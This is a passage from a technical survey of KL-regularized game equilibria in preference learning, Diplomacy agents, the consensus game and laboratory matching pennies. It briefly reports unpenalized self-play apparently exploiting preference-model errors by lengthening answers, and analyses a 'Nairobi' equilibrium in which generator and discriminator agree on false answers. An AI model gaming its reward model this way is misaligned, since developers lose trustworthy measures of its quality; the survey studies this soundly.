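Every answer keeps at least τ/(τ + 1/2) of its reference probability, because a win rate can't be negative. At τ = 0.1, that is a sixth. The denominator must also be positive, so no answer can beat the policy by a margin of τ or more, however rarely the reference gives it. Under the reverse penalty, the possible margin grows as the answer becomes rarer under the reference.

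The difference is large in the two-answer example, where 80% of raters prefer an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time:

| τ | Probability of the popular answer, reverse penalty | Probability of the popular answer, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35% | 1.42% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 84% |
| 0.008 | almost 100% | 97.4% |

Under the forward penalty at τ = 0.1, the popular answer takes over, because the penalty for making a rare answer common is small. At τ = 0.008, the unpopular answer still keeps a 2.6% share, because the penalty for dropping a common answer grows without limit.

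The forward penalty doesn't penalize the model for giving probability to texts outside the reference's range. It therefore offers little protection to a developer who wants it because the preference model is unreliable on unfamiliar texts.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, tested both directions in real training. They started from SPPO, a self-play method that multiplies each answer's probability according to its win rate and has no penalty for leaving the reference, and added a penalty term to its training loss. Their models learned from PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language-model judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. After three rounds of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored as follows:

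| Penalty and weight | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| Forward, 0.1 | 36.6% | 1,948 |
| Reverse, 0.5 | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| Both | 41.8% | 2,465 |

On Mistral-7B, combining the two directions gave the best result, raising the score from 28.5% to 35.4%. The reverse penalty alone reached 34.2%. On Gemma-2-2B, the reverse penalty added only 1.3 points. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Tang and colleagues tuned the type and weight of the penalty but kept the default settings in their replication of SPPO.

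In the Mistral experiments, answers got longer and won more comparisons as the reverse weight increased, but got shorter and won fewer as the forward weight increased. The equilibrium formula doesn't predict the effect of the reverse weight. A heavy enough reverse penalty must return the policy to the base model, which averaged 1,676 characters and won 14.7% of comparisons. The weights tested may have been too small for that to happen, or three rounds may have left the policies far from any equilibrium.

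Tang and colleagues attribute the forward penalty's lower win rate to the fact that it doesn't curve at least as strongly as entropy, which their convergence proof requires. Their implementation could also explain the result. It estimates the forward divergence from five answers drawn from the current policy, with clipping to keep the gradients stable. An answer that the policy has nearly dropped will seldom be among the five, and clipping limits its effect when it is. The experiment therefore weakened the penalty on dropping answers, which is the feature that most distinguishes the forward equilibrium.

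When the policy stops changing, the loss of Tang and colleagues balances the penalty against win rates multiplied by the step size. The effective temperature is therefore proportional to the penalty's weight divided by the step size, so the weights in these runs aren't values of τ either. A weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that their penalty was some 60 times as strong as the one Munos and colleagues used.

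The reverse penalty also made answers more varied. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, fell from 0.758 without a penalty to 0.691 with it. When the reference has many good answers, the trained model keeps that variety, as the equilibrium formula would suggest, even though people often associate the reverse direction with a narrow range of answers.

### Resetting the reference

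Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the penalty moves the solution away from the Nash equilibrium of the original game, so a method that converges to the regularized equilibrium fails to capture what people prefer. They keep the penalty but solve the game in rounds, starting with the original reference and then using each round's solution as the reference for the next.

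In the two-answer game, each round adds (p − 1/2)/τ to the log-odds, whatever the log-odds were at the start of the round. After k rounds,

log(π1/π2) = log(μ1/μ2) + k(p − 1/2)/τ.

This is the formula for a single equilibrium with the original reference and a temperature of τ/k. With p = 0.8, a reference probability of 1% and τ = 0.1, the popular answer gets 17% after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three. A developer who never reset the reference but set τ to 0.033 would also end at 99%.

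With three or more answers the match is no longer exact. Adding up the equilibrium conditions of k rounds gives

log π_k(y) = log μ(y) + (k/τ) P(y ≻ π̄) + constant,

where π̄ is the average of the k solutions. The latest policy is the best reply at temperature τ/k, but to the average of all the rounds' solutions, including its own. In the 90–10 cycle at τ = 0.1, the first solution is 42% A, 16% B and 43% C. The second is 28%, 30% and 42%, while a single equilibrium at τ = 0.05 gives 35%, 24% and 40%. The third is 30%, 36% and 34%, so the policy spirals in towards the even split that raters' preferences alone would produce.

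Wang and colleagues prove that the solutions converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. *COMAL* (2024) proves a similar result for the same procedure, assuming that some Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the starting model can give. That assumption holds in the cycle but fails whenever there is a majority winner, because the only Nash equilibrium then gives that winner all the probability. The two-answer formula shows that resets still approach this equilibrium.

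Resets don't always remove the influence of the original model. In the earlier example where raters split evenly between A and B and prefer either to C, B stays four times as likely as A through any number of resets, provided both beat C by the same margin.

The Nash-MD bound suggests one reason to reset the reference instead of lowering τ. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows with 1/τ², so solving one game at τ/k takes k² times as many steps as solving one at τ, while solving k games at τ takes only k times as many. Resetting can therefore weaken the penalty in fewer steps, although errors can build up from round to round.

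#### The version used in training

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a policy has reached the equilibrium of a round, so they reset after a preset number of steps. They also save memory by using one frozen copy of the model as both the reference and the opponent. Solving such a round exactly gives

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_k)/τ),

which is the best reply to the previous policy. As Tang and colleagues point out, this is the multiplicative update of unpenalized self-play. In the cycle it behaves very differently from the procedure in the theorem. From the same start, C's probability goes to 67%, 99% and 84%, and then B takes over with more than 90%. The policy keeps chasing the answer that beats its previous favourite. Stopping each round early, as real training does, softens these swings, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover this version.

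The reported results are nevertheless good. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety and scored its answers with a separate model that gives lower numbers to safer text. On one set of prompts, the average score fell from 6.4 before training to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after successive rounds. Training without self-play on the same number of prompts lowered it to −4.2. GPT-4o rated the third-round model better than the original in 79.5% of comparisons and worse in 9.6%. General ability changed much less. A Llama-3-8B model's average over six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0 in four rounds.

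The method also did clearly better with a moving reference than with the original reference kept throughout. This fits the paper's theory, but it would also happen if the penalty had been too strong. Three resets at one penalty weight act much like a fixed reference at a third of that weight, so separating the two explanations requires a fixed-reference run at the lower weight.

### Faster methods with the original target

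In a cycle, a policy that responds to its current opponent always lags slightly behind, because the opponent is responding too. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* corrects for this with the extragradient method, which makes a trial update, then returns to the starting point and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy. The reference stays fixed, and the method converges to the regularized equilibrium.

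With exact win rates, each step multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − ητ, which is eventually faster than the 1/T rate of Nash-MD. But the proof requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. At τ = 0.1, the bound on the error halves about every 49 steps with three answers, but takes more than 13 million steps to halve with a million answers, so the theorem can't explain quick progress in a language model.

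*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds a temporary second anchor. Besides the penalty for leaving μ, each round penalizes departures from the previous round's policy. With σ for the second weight, the solution of a round satisfies

(τ + σ) log π_{k+1}(y) = τ log μ(y) + σ log π_k(y) + P(y ≻ π_{k+1}) + constant.

Once the policy stops changing, the two σ terms cancel and leave the ordinary equilibrium condition. The second anchor therefore makes each round easier to solve without changing the equilibrium. If τ is zero, only the moving anchor remains, and the formula describes the resets of Magnetic Preference Optimization. In the two-answer game, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium log-odds by σ/(τ + σ). When σ is ten times τ, as in the paper's simulations, the distance shrinks by one eleventh each round.

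| Method | Reference | Solution it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Fixed | Regularized equilibrium |
| Extragradient | Fixed | Regularized equilibrium |
| Proximal point (Nash Prox) | Fixed, with a second anchor that follows the policy | Regularized equilibrium |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, COMAL | Reset to the latest solution | Nash equilibrium without a penalty |
| SPPO | None | Nash equilibrium without a penalty |

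The 2025 extragradient experiments compared training with fixed and moving references. Each method trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts for ten epochs, and its two best checkpoints were compared with those of the other methods. The extragradient policies beat the reference in about 77% of comparisons, against 73% for Nash-MD and 70% to 72% for Magnetic Preference Optimization. In direct comparisons, they beat Nash-MD 53% to 56% of the time and Magnetic Preference Optimization 51% to 53%. The moving reference in Magnetic Preference Optimization therefore gave it no advantage here, although the margin is small and the checkpoints were chosen by their win rates against the reference.

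The language-model experiment also departs from the theory, in which the method draws answers evenly from all possible answers. Because almost all strings of words are gibberish, the experiment instead sampled from the current policy at a temperature of 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position.

Magnetic Preference Optimization beat the reference by a smaller margin than Nash-MD did, but it beat Nash-MD directly. The paper therefore describes its preference model as non-transitive, but these results don't form a cycle, because ranking Magnetic Preference Optimization first, Nash-MD second and the reference last agrees with every majority. The results conflict only with the stricter Bradley–Terry assumption that a single score per policy explains the size of each majority.

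*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tested Nash Prox, the practical version of its method, on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Nash Prox replaces separate rounds with a second anchor, which is a moving average of the policy. A larger model, acting as judge, preferred Nash Prox's answers to online IPO's in 56.3% of comparisons and to online DPO's in 53.4%, with margins of error of 1.7 points. The experiment left out Nash-MD and the extragradient method because the available code would have needed roughly a thousand GPU-hours per configuration.

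### Reasons to keep the anchor

Wang and colleagues are right that the regularized equilibrium differs from the one that raters' preferences alone would select. The difference matters most when τ is high. At τ = 0.008, the earlier bound limits how far raters can prefer another answer, so resetting the reference would correct little, except where that answer is extremely rare under the reference, such as a long text in a style the model seldom sustains.

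Removing the anchor also relies on the preference model being right about unfamiliar answers. Suppose raters would reject a rare answer by 80 to 20, but the preference model was trained on few answers like it and estimates 80 to 20 in its favour. Resetting then raises the bad answer's probability just as it did the popular answer's, to 17% after one round and 99% after three. The procedure can't distinguish an answer that is rare because of a flaw in the base model from one that is rare for good reason.

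Tang and colleagues found signs of this problem when they ran unpenalized SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine rounds. The model's length-controlled score peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 22.9% in the eighth. Its average response length rose from 2,051 characters in the third round to 3,402 in the ninth. They think the policy was exploiting errors in the preference model. The longer responses fit that explanation, though repeated training on a limited set of prompts could also have lowered the score.

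The penalty can also make the game easier to learn from a limited number of comparisons. Suppose the estimate of p in a two-answer game is wrong by e. Without a penalty, a developer who picks the wrong answer loses |p − 1/2| in win rate, which can be nearly as large as e. With a penalty, the error shifts the policy's log-odds by e/τ, and the loss in penalized payoff is τ times the KL divergence between the learned and the correct policy, which is at most e²/(8τ). An error of two percentage points lowers the penalized payoff by at most about 0.05 points at τ = 0.1 and 0.6 points at τ = 0.008, compared with a loss of up to two points in win rate without a penalty.

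*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* proves a general version of this squared relationship. The result assumes that preferences depend on known features of the answers, and holds for any penalty with enough curvature, not only KL. Nayak, Yang and colleagues, in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, bound the total loss over T rounds of learning. With the KL penalty, their bound grows with log T divided by the KL weight, while the usual bound grows with √T. If we take both formulas at face value and ignore constants, their bound becomes smaller than the usual one only after about 3.5 million rounds at a KL weight of 0.008.

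These results measure how fast a method learns the regularized solution, so they don't address the complaint that it is the wrong solution. A developer who wants to approach the solution of the unpenalized game has to keep lowering τ as the data improve. If τ falls in proportion to e, the loss e²/(8τ) is again proportional to e, and the statistical advantage disappears. The advantage remains only for a developer who wants the anchor anyway or can accept the bias it causes.

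A very small τ can also greatly increase the number of samples training needs. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study a method that repeatedly samples from its own policy and updates it. They construct a game in which this method has at least a 50% chance of remaining far from equilibrium until it has drawn about e^(1/(4τ))/8 samples. That is nearly five trillion samples at τ = 0.008, but fewer than two at τ = 0.1, where the result rules out nothing. As described earlier, the equilibrium under a weak penalty can depend on answers that training almost never samples, and this causes the delay.

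The proposed remedy is a second policy that looks for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game. Resetting the reference doesn't remove the difficulty, because the policy still has to find the rare answer in the first round before later rounds can make it common.

### Distance from equilibrium in trained models

The papers on the extragradient and proximal-point methods measured the distance from equilibrium in small simulated games by calculating how much an opponent could gain against each policy by switching to its best reply. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of measure in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. For language models, these three papers report only win rates and scores from benchmarks or safety models, as do Munos and colleagues and Tang and colleagues. These results don't measure how close a model is to its equilibrium.

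A partial check would take fairly little compute. At equilibrium, for any two answers, τ times the difference in log(π/μ) equals the difference in their win rates against the model's own answers. If one answer wins 60% and another 45%, and τ is 0.05, training must have raised the first answer's log-probability by 3 more than the second's. The log-probabilities come directly from the two models. Comparing an answer with 400 of the model's own would estimate its win rate to within about five points.

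Passing this test on sampled answers wouldn't prove that a model is at equilibrium, because an answer it almost never gives might still beat it. To look for such answers, a developer could freeze the model and train a new policy against it. If that policy won by more than its extra penalty, the frozen model would not be at equilibrium.

The summarization results already allow a rough version of that test. If the self-play policy were at the exact equilibrium, a rival could win 59.2% of comparisons with it only if the rival's KL divergence from the reference were at least 11.5 units larger (0.092/0.008). The policy trained with a 12.5% share of the reference in its opponent did win 59.2%. Measuring both policies' divergences could therefore show that self-play had not reached the equilibrium, though PaLM 2 Large judged the comparisons, rather than the preference model used in training.

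Win rates are a poor substitute for such measurements. In the simulated games of *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, online DPO diverged, unsurprisingly, since it is designed to find a different solution. Online IPO is designed to find the regularized equilibrium, yet when a language model was trained with each method, the judge preferred online DPO's answers to online IPO's in 52.8% of comparisons.

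## Diplomacy and the consensus game: references that carry a convention

In the preference game, the penalty pulls the policy away from what raters' choices alone would select, and it is justified largely because the preference model has errors. When players succeed only by matching one another, a reference can raise their payoffs even if the payoffs contain no errors.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria. A third is for each driver to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average payoff of 1/2. Nothing in the payoffs favours left over right, so two drivers who each work out an equilibrium alone may choose different ones and collide.

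Now give both drivers a reference policy that keeps left 70% of the time, as local traffic does, and a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from it. If the other driver keeps left with probability x, keeping left pays x and keeping right pays 1 − x. At equilibrium both drivers have the same x, which satisfies

log(x/(1 − x)) = log(0.7/0.3) + (2x − 1)/τ.

In the two-answer preference game, the last term was a constant. Here it grows with x, so a habit can sustain itself:

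| τ | Left convention | Unstable mixture | Right convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% keep left | none | none |
| 0.5 | 93% | none | none |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 36% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 45% | 0.01% |

When τ is below about 0.27, the equilibrium is no longer unique. The uniqueness proof for the preference game relies on dᵀPd being zero, which is true because one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the corresponding quantity is the sum of the squared differences between two policies, which is positive, so there can be two different solutions.

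The reference still determines where the drivers end up if they start from it. A driver who expects 70% of others to keep left will keep left more often than that, and the other driver responds likewise. Repeated replies therefore lead to the left convention at every temperature τ, as does lowering τ gradually from a high value. At τ = 0.2, the drivers' chance of matching rises from 58% under the reference to 99.4%, but a driver from the left convention who meets one from the right convention matches only 2% of the time.

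At low temperatures a 51% reference would work almost as well, because it only has to tip the first replies towards one side. Closeness to the reference doesn't explain the choice, because the coin toss is closer, with a KL divergence of 0.09 from the reference compared with 0.36 for always keeping left. Choosing the closest Nash equilibrium in the preference game would therefore give the coin toss.

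### Which equilibrium the path leads to

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) proves that in coordination games with two players and two actions, one branch of logit equilibria exists at every temperature and the others appear in pairs below a critical temperature. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes how economists use the branch that starts from uniform play to select an equilibrium. In its example, players earn $1.80 for coordinating on one option and $0.90 for coordinating on another, and the branch leads to the $1.80 option.

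A non-uniform reference can lead to the worse option. If matching on the right pays 2 and matching on the left still pays 1, a driver who expects 70% of others to keep left has an expected payoff of 0.7 from keeping left and 0.6 from keeping right. Repeated replies then lead everyone to keep left, whereas from a uniform reference they would lead everyone to keep right.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study players who change the temperature as they learn. They prove that temporarily raising it can multiply or divide everyone's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, because play may leave one convention and settle in another. The final temperature therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself. With more actions, even the selection rule is hard to state. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*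 (2026) derives one for a logarithmic regularizer, but it doesn't apply to logit responses.

### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of them. In an unfinished game, each player's score is their number of centres squared, divided by the sum of the squares for all players, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

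In Diplomacy, all players move at once, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order names the exact move that player makes. Two allies may have several equally good attacks and must choose the same one. The seven players' scores add up to a constant, but two players can gain together at the others' expense, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply.

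Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, they put one agent among six copies of another:

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
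| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

SearchBot is an older agent that plans with models trained on human games. The two DORA runs used the same method with different random seeds. A difference in skill alone can't explain these results, since a stronger agent should score above 14.3% when it plays against six copies of the other, and no agent in either pair does. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably converged to several incompatible equilibria, each strong only among agents that share it.

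### Planning close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed piKL, a planning method that takes its reference from people. They first train a network to imitate human moves. The planner then maximizes each player's expected score minus τ times the KL divergence from the imitation policy. (The Diplomacy papers write λ for this weight and τ for the reference.)

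The planner runs many rounds of simulated play for a single turn. Let Q_t(a) be the average payoff that action a would have earned against the other players' moves in the first t rounds. The next policy is

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ exp((Q_t(a) + τ log μ(a))/(κ_t + τ)),

where κ_t shrinks towards zero. Early on, a large κ_t spreads the choices out. Once κ_t is negligible, the formula becomes μ(a)·exp(Q(a)/τ), the form that the regularized equilibrium takes in the preference game.

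The average policy ends up diverging from the reference by at most the range of possible payoffs divided by τ. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies also approximate a Nash equilibrium. For more players, Jacob and colleagues prove only that average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalized game, meaning that no player would gain by committing to one policy in advance. A game can have many such equilibria, so the theorem doesn't determine which one piKL finds.

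#### Strength and human likeness

Jacob and colleagues first tested the idea in chess and Go with ordinary tree search, which implicitly applies a forward KL penalty. An imitation model predicted 53.2% of the moves of chess players rated about 1900. Adding search raised this to 54.3% at a moderate penalty, but lowered it to 52.4% at a weak one. In Go, search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%, but lowered it to 57.1% at the weakest penalty. At some settings, the model with search won over 90% of games against the imitation model and still predicted human moves better. Strong players plan ahead, so a model that adds some planning can resemble them more than one that only copies their moves.

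In Diplomacy, piKL with τ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With τ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than planning without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. Its advantage over unpenalized planning was less certain in a mixed pool of agents, where piKL averaged 32.9% and the best unpenalized planner 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The imitation policy averaged 7.9%.

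A penalty as small as 0.001 can help because conventions matter most between options of nearly equal value. If payoffs are shares of the final score, a gain of one percentage point multiplies an action's odds by 22,000 at τ = 0.001, so the reference rarely prevents a clear improvement. When two attacks are equally promising, the payoffs cancel and only the reference affects which one the planner supports. At τ = 0.1, the same gain multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so the planner stays much closer to the reference.

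### A different temperature for each player

People differ in how closely they follow typical play, just as estimates of λ vary between people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces piKL's single weight with a probability distribution. In each round of planning, every simulated player draws a weight from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. The agent then plays the policy for 0.0001, which is a strong reply to players modelled as staying fairly close to human habits. On the opening turn it uses higher weights, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

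The same planner also generated the games for self-play training, with the human reference fixed throughout. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named for the weights used in training.

Both agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Two other agents, DORA and BRBot, also took part. BRBot had learned to exploit the imitation policy. Each agent played 50 games, and each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The organizers paid the people by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to collude, and ended games at random so that nobody could plan for a known last turn.

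| Agent | Average score with people | Tournament rank | Average score among programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error. Two people had higher average scores than either Diplodocus agent, but one played two games and the other played one. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the errors are too large to conclude that Diplodocus beats the best people, or to distinguish it clearly from BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

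The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than the errors, but it can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because DORA also used no human data. The games among programs offer a closer comparison, in which starting self-play from human data without a penalty scored 15%. Keeping the proposed moves human during training raised the score to 20%, still well below Diplodocus. However, five of the eight programs in that test population used the same kind of planner as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

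Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a Diplodocus agent as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. An expert who chose Diplodocus-High called Diplodocus-Low very weak. All three criticized DORA's play, including its habit of picking fights and its failure to anticipate how people would react.

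#### A language model with the same target

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate the output of piKL planning. Their reference was DipNet, a network from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), trained on more than 150,000 human games. A turn can allow over 10^64 combinations of orders, so the language model chooses orders one unit at a time, much as it writes text one token at a time. Xu and colleagues prove that the right targets for each unit, given the orders already chosen, together reproduce the target distribution over whole turns.

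DipLLM averaged 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, a stronger successor to these Diplomacy agents. DipLLM was trained on about 1.5% as much data as Cicero is estimated to have used. Cicero played without its planner in that test, but DipLLM also scored above the 14.3% average against six copies of Cicero that used the planner. None of these games had human players, so they don't show whether DipLLM kept enough of the human convention to cooperate with people.

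### Two readings of one language model

Developers can ask a language model to write an answer or to judge a proposed one, and the two methods sometimes give different answers. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) turned this problem into a coordination game between a generator and a discriminator built from the same model.

A fair coin toss sets a label, "correct" or "incorrect". The generator sees the label and picks an answer from a fixed list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the label. Both get 1 if the guess matches the label and 0 otherwise.

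These payoffs don't depend on the truth. When asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could always answer Nairobi to signal "correct" and Honolulu to signal "incorrect". If the discriminator reads the answers that way, both players earn the maximum. Jacob and colleagues exclude such equilibria by penalizing each player for moving away from its initial policy, which comes from the language model.

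"The Consensus Game" builds the generator's initial policy by prompting the model for a correct answer and for an incorrect one. For each candidate answer, it divides the probability under one prompt by the sum of the probabilities under both, then rescales the results over the candidates. An answer that is likely under both prompts therefore gets less weight than one that is likely only under the prompt for a correct answer. The discriminator's initial policy comes from the model's judgements of each answer, rescaled in a similar way.

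The updates follow piKL. With v for the label and y for the answer, the generator's running payoff is

Q_G(y | v) = half the average, over past rounds, of π_D(v | y).

Its next policy is proportional to

exp((Q_G(y | v) + τ log μ_G(y | v))/(1/(ηt) + τ)).

The discriminator does the same with π_G(y | v) in place of π_D(v | y). Both τ and the learning rate η are 0.1. The calculation runs for 5,000 rounds, which takes about a fifth of a second with four candidates, and it never changes the language model.

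#### The Nairobi equilibrium

With two candidates and initial policies that treat the two labels symmetrically, these equations become the two drivers' equations. The payoffs here have a factor of one half, so a weight of 0.1 corresponds to τ = 0.2 in the drivers' table. At this weight, if both initial policies favour the truthful reading by 70 to 30, each player ends up putting 99.7% probability on it. The Nairobi equilibrium, which puts only 1.9% on the truthful reading, still exists despite the penalty. The players avoid it because they start from policies that favour the truthful reading.

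Suppose the initial policies disagree, with the generator giving the truthful reading 40% and the discriminator giving it 80%. The updates raise these probabilities to 99.0% and 99.8%. When τ is small, agreeing on the truthful reading incurs a smaller total penalty than agreeing on the false one if the two initial log-odds add up to more than zero. Here they are −0.41 and 1.39, so the players agree on the reading favored by the more confident player, and they would do the same if that player were confidently wrong.

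The formal guarantees are weaker than the behavior in this example. Jacob and colleagues prove that average joint play approaches the penalized game's coarse correlated equilibria. A small change to the penalty would make the policies themselves converge to a regularized Nash equilibrium, but they found this unnecessary in practice. Their bound on the KL divergence from the initial policy is roughly 1/τ, or 10. A player could therefore settle on an answer with an initial probability of one in 22,000, so the bound does little to keep answers reasonable.

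#### Benchmark results from 2023

The experiments used LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These are percentages of correct answers on tests of school science (ARC-Challenge), reading comprehension (RACE-High), general knowledge (MMLU), and helpful, honest and harmless replies (HHH):

| Test and model size | Original generator | Rescaled generator | Rescaled discriminator | Discriminator after the game |
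|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, the 7B model's 58.3% beat the 56.0% reported for LLaMA-65B and the 53.0% for Google's PaLM-540B. Rescaling the generator before the game began supplied 9.2 of the 11 points gained. The game added more on RACE-High and on MMLU with the larger model. On HHH, the game scored eight points below the discriminator alone, though giving the two players different weights brought accuracy back to 70.6%. On grade-school mathematics, it was within half a point of a majority vote over the model's sampled answers.

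Current models are far stronger than these, and later work mainly treats the method as a starting point. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) objects that the original paper never formally defined its game, and gives a definition with a generator and a verifier. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses the consensus game as a baseline for a system in which several discriminators judge the answers of a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

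### Default meanings of words

Language depends on such conventions. Any assignment of words to colours would work if speakers and listeners shared it, including one that swaps blue and purple. In *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023), the reference policies are the words' default meanings, and the penalized game allows small departures that make communication easier in context. If "some" can mean either "some but not all" or "all", while "all" can mean only "all", the players come to use "some" to mean "some but not all", as people usually do.

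Across four tasks in which people rated how likely a word was to refer to each object, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.960. The correlation was 0.951 for the rational speech act model, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other step by step, and 0.736 for default meanings alone. On a larger set of colour descriptions written by people, the equilibrium picked the intended colour 83.6% of the time. A listener that used only the default meanings was right 83.3% of the time, partly because it had learned those meanings from descriptions written with all three colours in view.

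## Matching pennies in the laboratory: estimating how rational players are

In the games so far, a designer chose the temperature. Economists who study people have to estimate the rationality parameter λ from the choices people make. Many of their estimates come from matching pennies, where players have no convention to settle on. Each of two players picks one of two actions. One player wins if the actions match and the other wins if they don't, so anyone who becomes predictable loses.

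### The own-prize effect

In 1995 the economist Jack Ochs published experiments with lopsided versions of the game. The row player chooses up or down, and the column player chooses left or right. The row player earns X points if they choose up and left, and 1 point if they choose down and right. In the other two cases the column player earns 1 point. Ochs set X to 1, 4 and 9 in different versions. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds against random opponents.

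The row player chooses up with probability p, and the column player chooses left with probability q. With X = 4, the row player's expected payoff is 4q from up and 1 − q from down, which are equal when q is 1/5. The column player's expected payoff is 1 − p from left and p from right, which are equal when p is 1/2. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, both players must be indifferent between their actions, because a player with a strictly better action would always choose it and the opponent would exploit that. So the Nash equilibrium is 50% up and 20% left.

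In the Nash equilibrium, for any X, the column player chooses left with probability 1/(1 + X) and the row player chooses up half the time. Raising X, the row player's prize, therefore changes only the column player's choices. If the row player chose up more than half the time to pursue the prize, the column player would always choose right.

In experiments, row players chose Up more often when the prize was larger. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, call this the own-payoff effect and describe it as the most common departure from Nash equilibrium in these games.

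Logit equilibrium predicts an effect in this direction. A player with finite λ responds only partly to payoff differences, so the column player still chooses left more than 20% of the time. Up then has a higher expected payoff than down, so the row player chooses it more than half the time.

The size of the effect depends on λ and on the payoff units. McKelvey and Palfrey converted Ochs's points into US cents at 1982 prices. The two roles had different exchange rates, so the row player's 4 points and the column player's 1 point both came to 1.114 cents, while the row player's 1 point came to 0.279 cents. At λ = 1.57 per cent of money, the logit equilibrium of the game with X = 4 is 61.0% up and 40.5% left. To check this, start with the row player:

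- Up pays 1.114 × 0.405 = 0.451 cents and down pays 0.279 × 0.595 = 0.166, a difference of 0.285. Multiplied by 1.57 this gives log-odds of 0.448, or 61.0%.
- Left pays 1.114 × 0.390 = 0.434 cents and right pays 1.114 × 0.610 = 0.680, a difference of −0.245. Multiplied by 1.57 this gives log-odds of −0.385, or 40.5%.

In periods 17 to 32 of the experiment, people chose "up" 57.3% of the time and "left" 39.3% of the time. Nash equilibrium's prediction for "left" is off by 19 percentage points, while logit equilibrium's is off by one.

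The conversion from points to money matters as much as λ. If a point is worth the same to both players, λ = 1.5 for each point predicts that up is played 73% of the time. With McKelvey and Palfrey's conversion, λ = 1.5 for each cent predicts 61%.

### Maximum likelihood

The value 1.57 comes from the data. For each candidate λ, one solves for the equilibrium, which gives a predicted p and q, and then calculates how probable the observed choices would be under those predictions. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the λ that makes them most probable. For periods 17 to 32, the logarithm of that probability, per choice by each player, is

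0.573 log p(λ) + 0.427 log(1 − p(λ)) + 0.393 log q(λ) + 0.607 log(1 − q(λ)).

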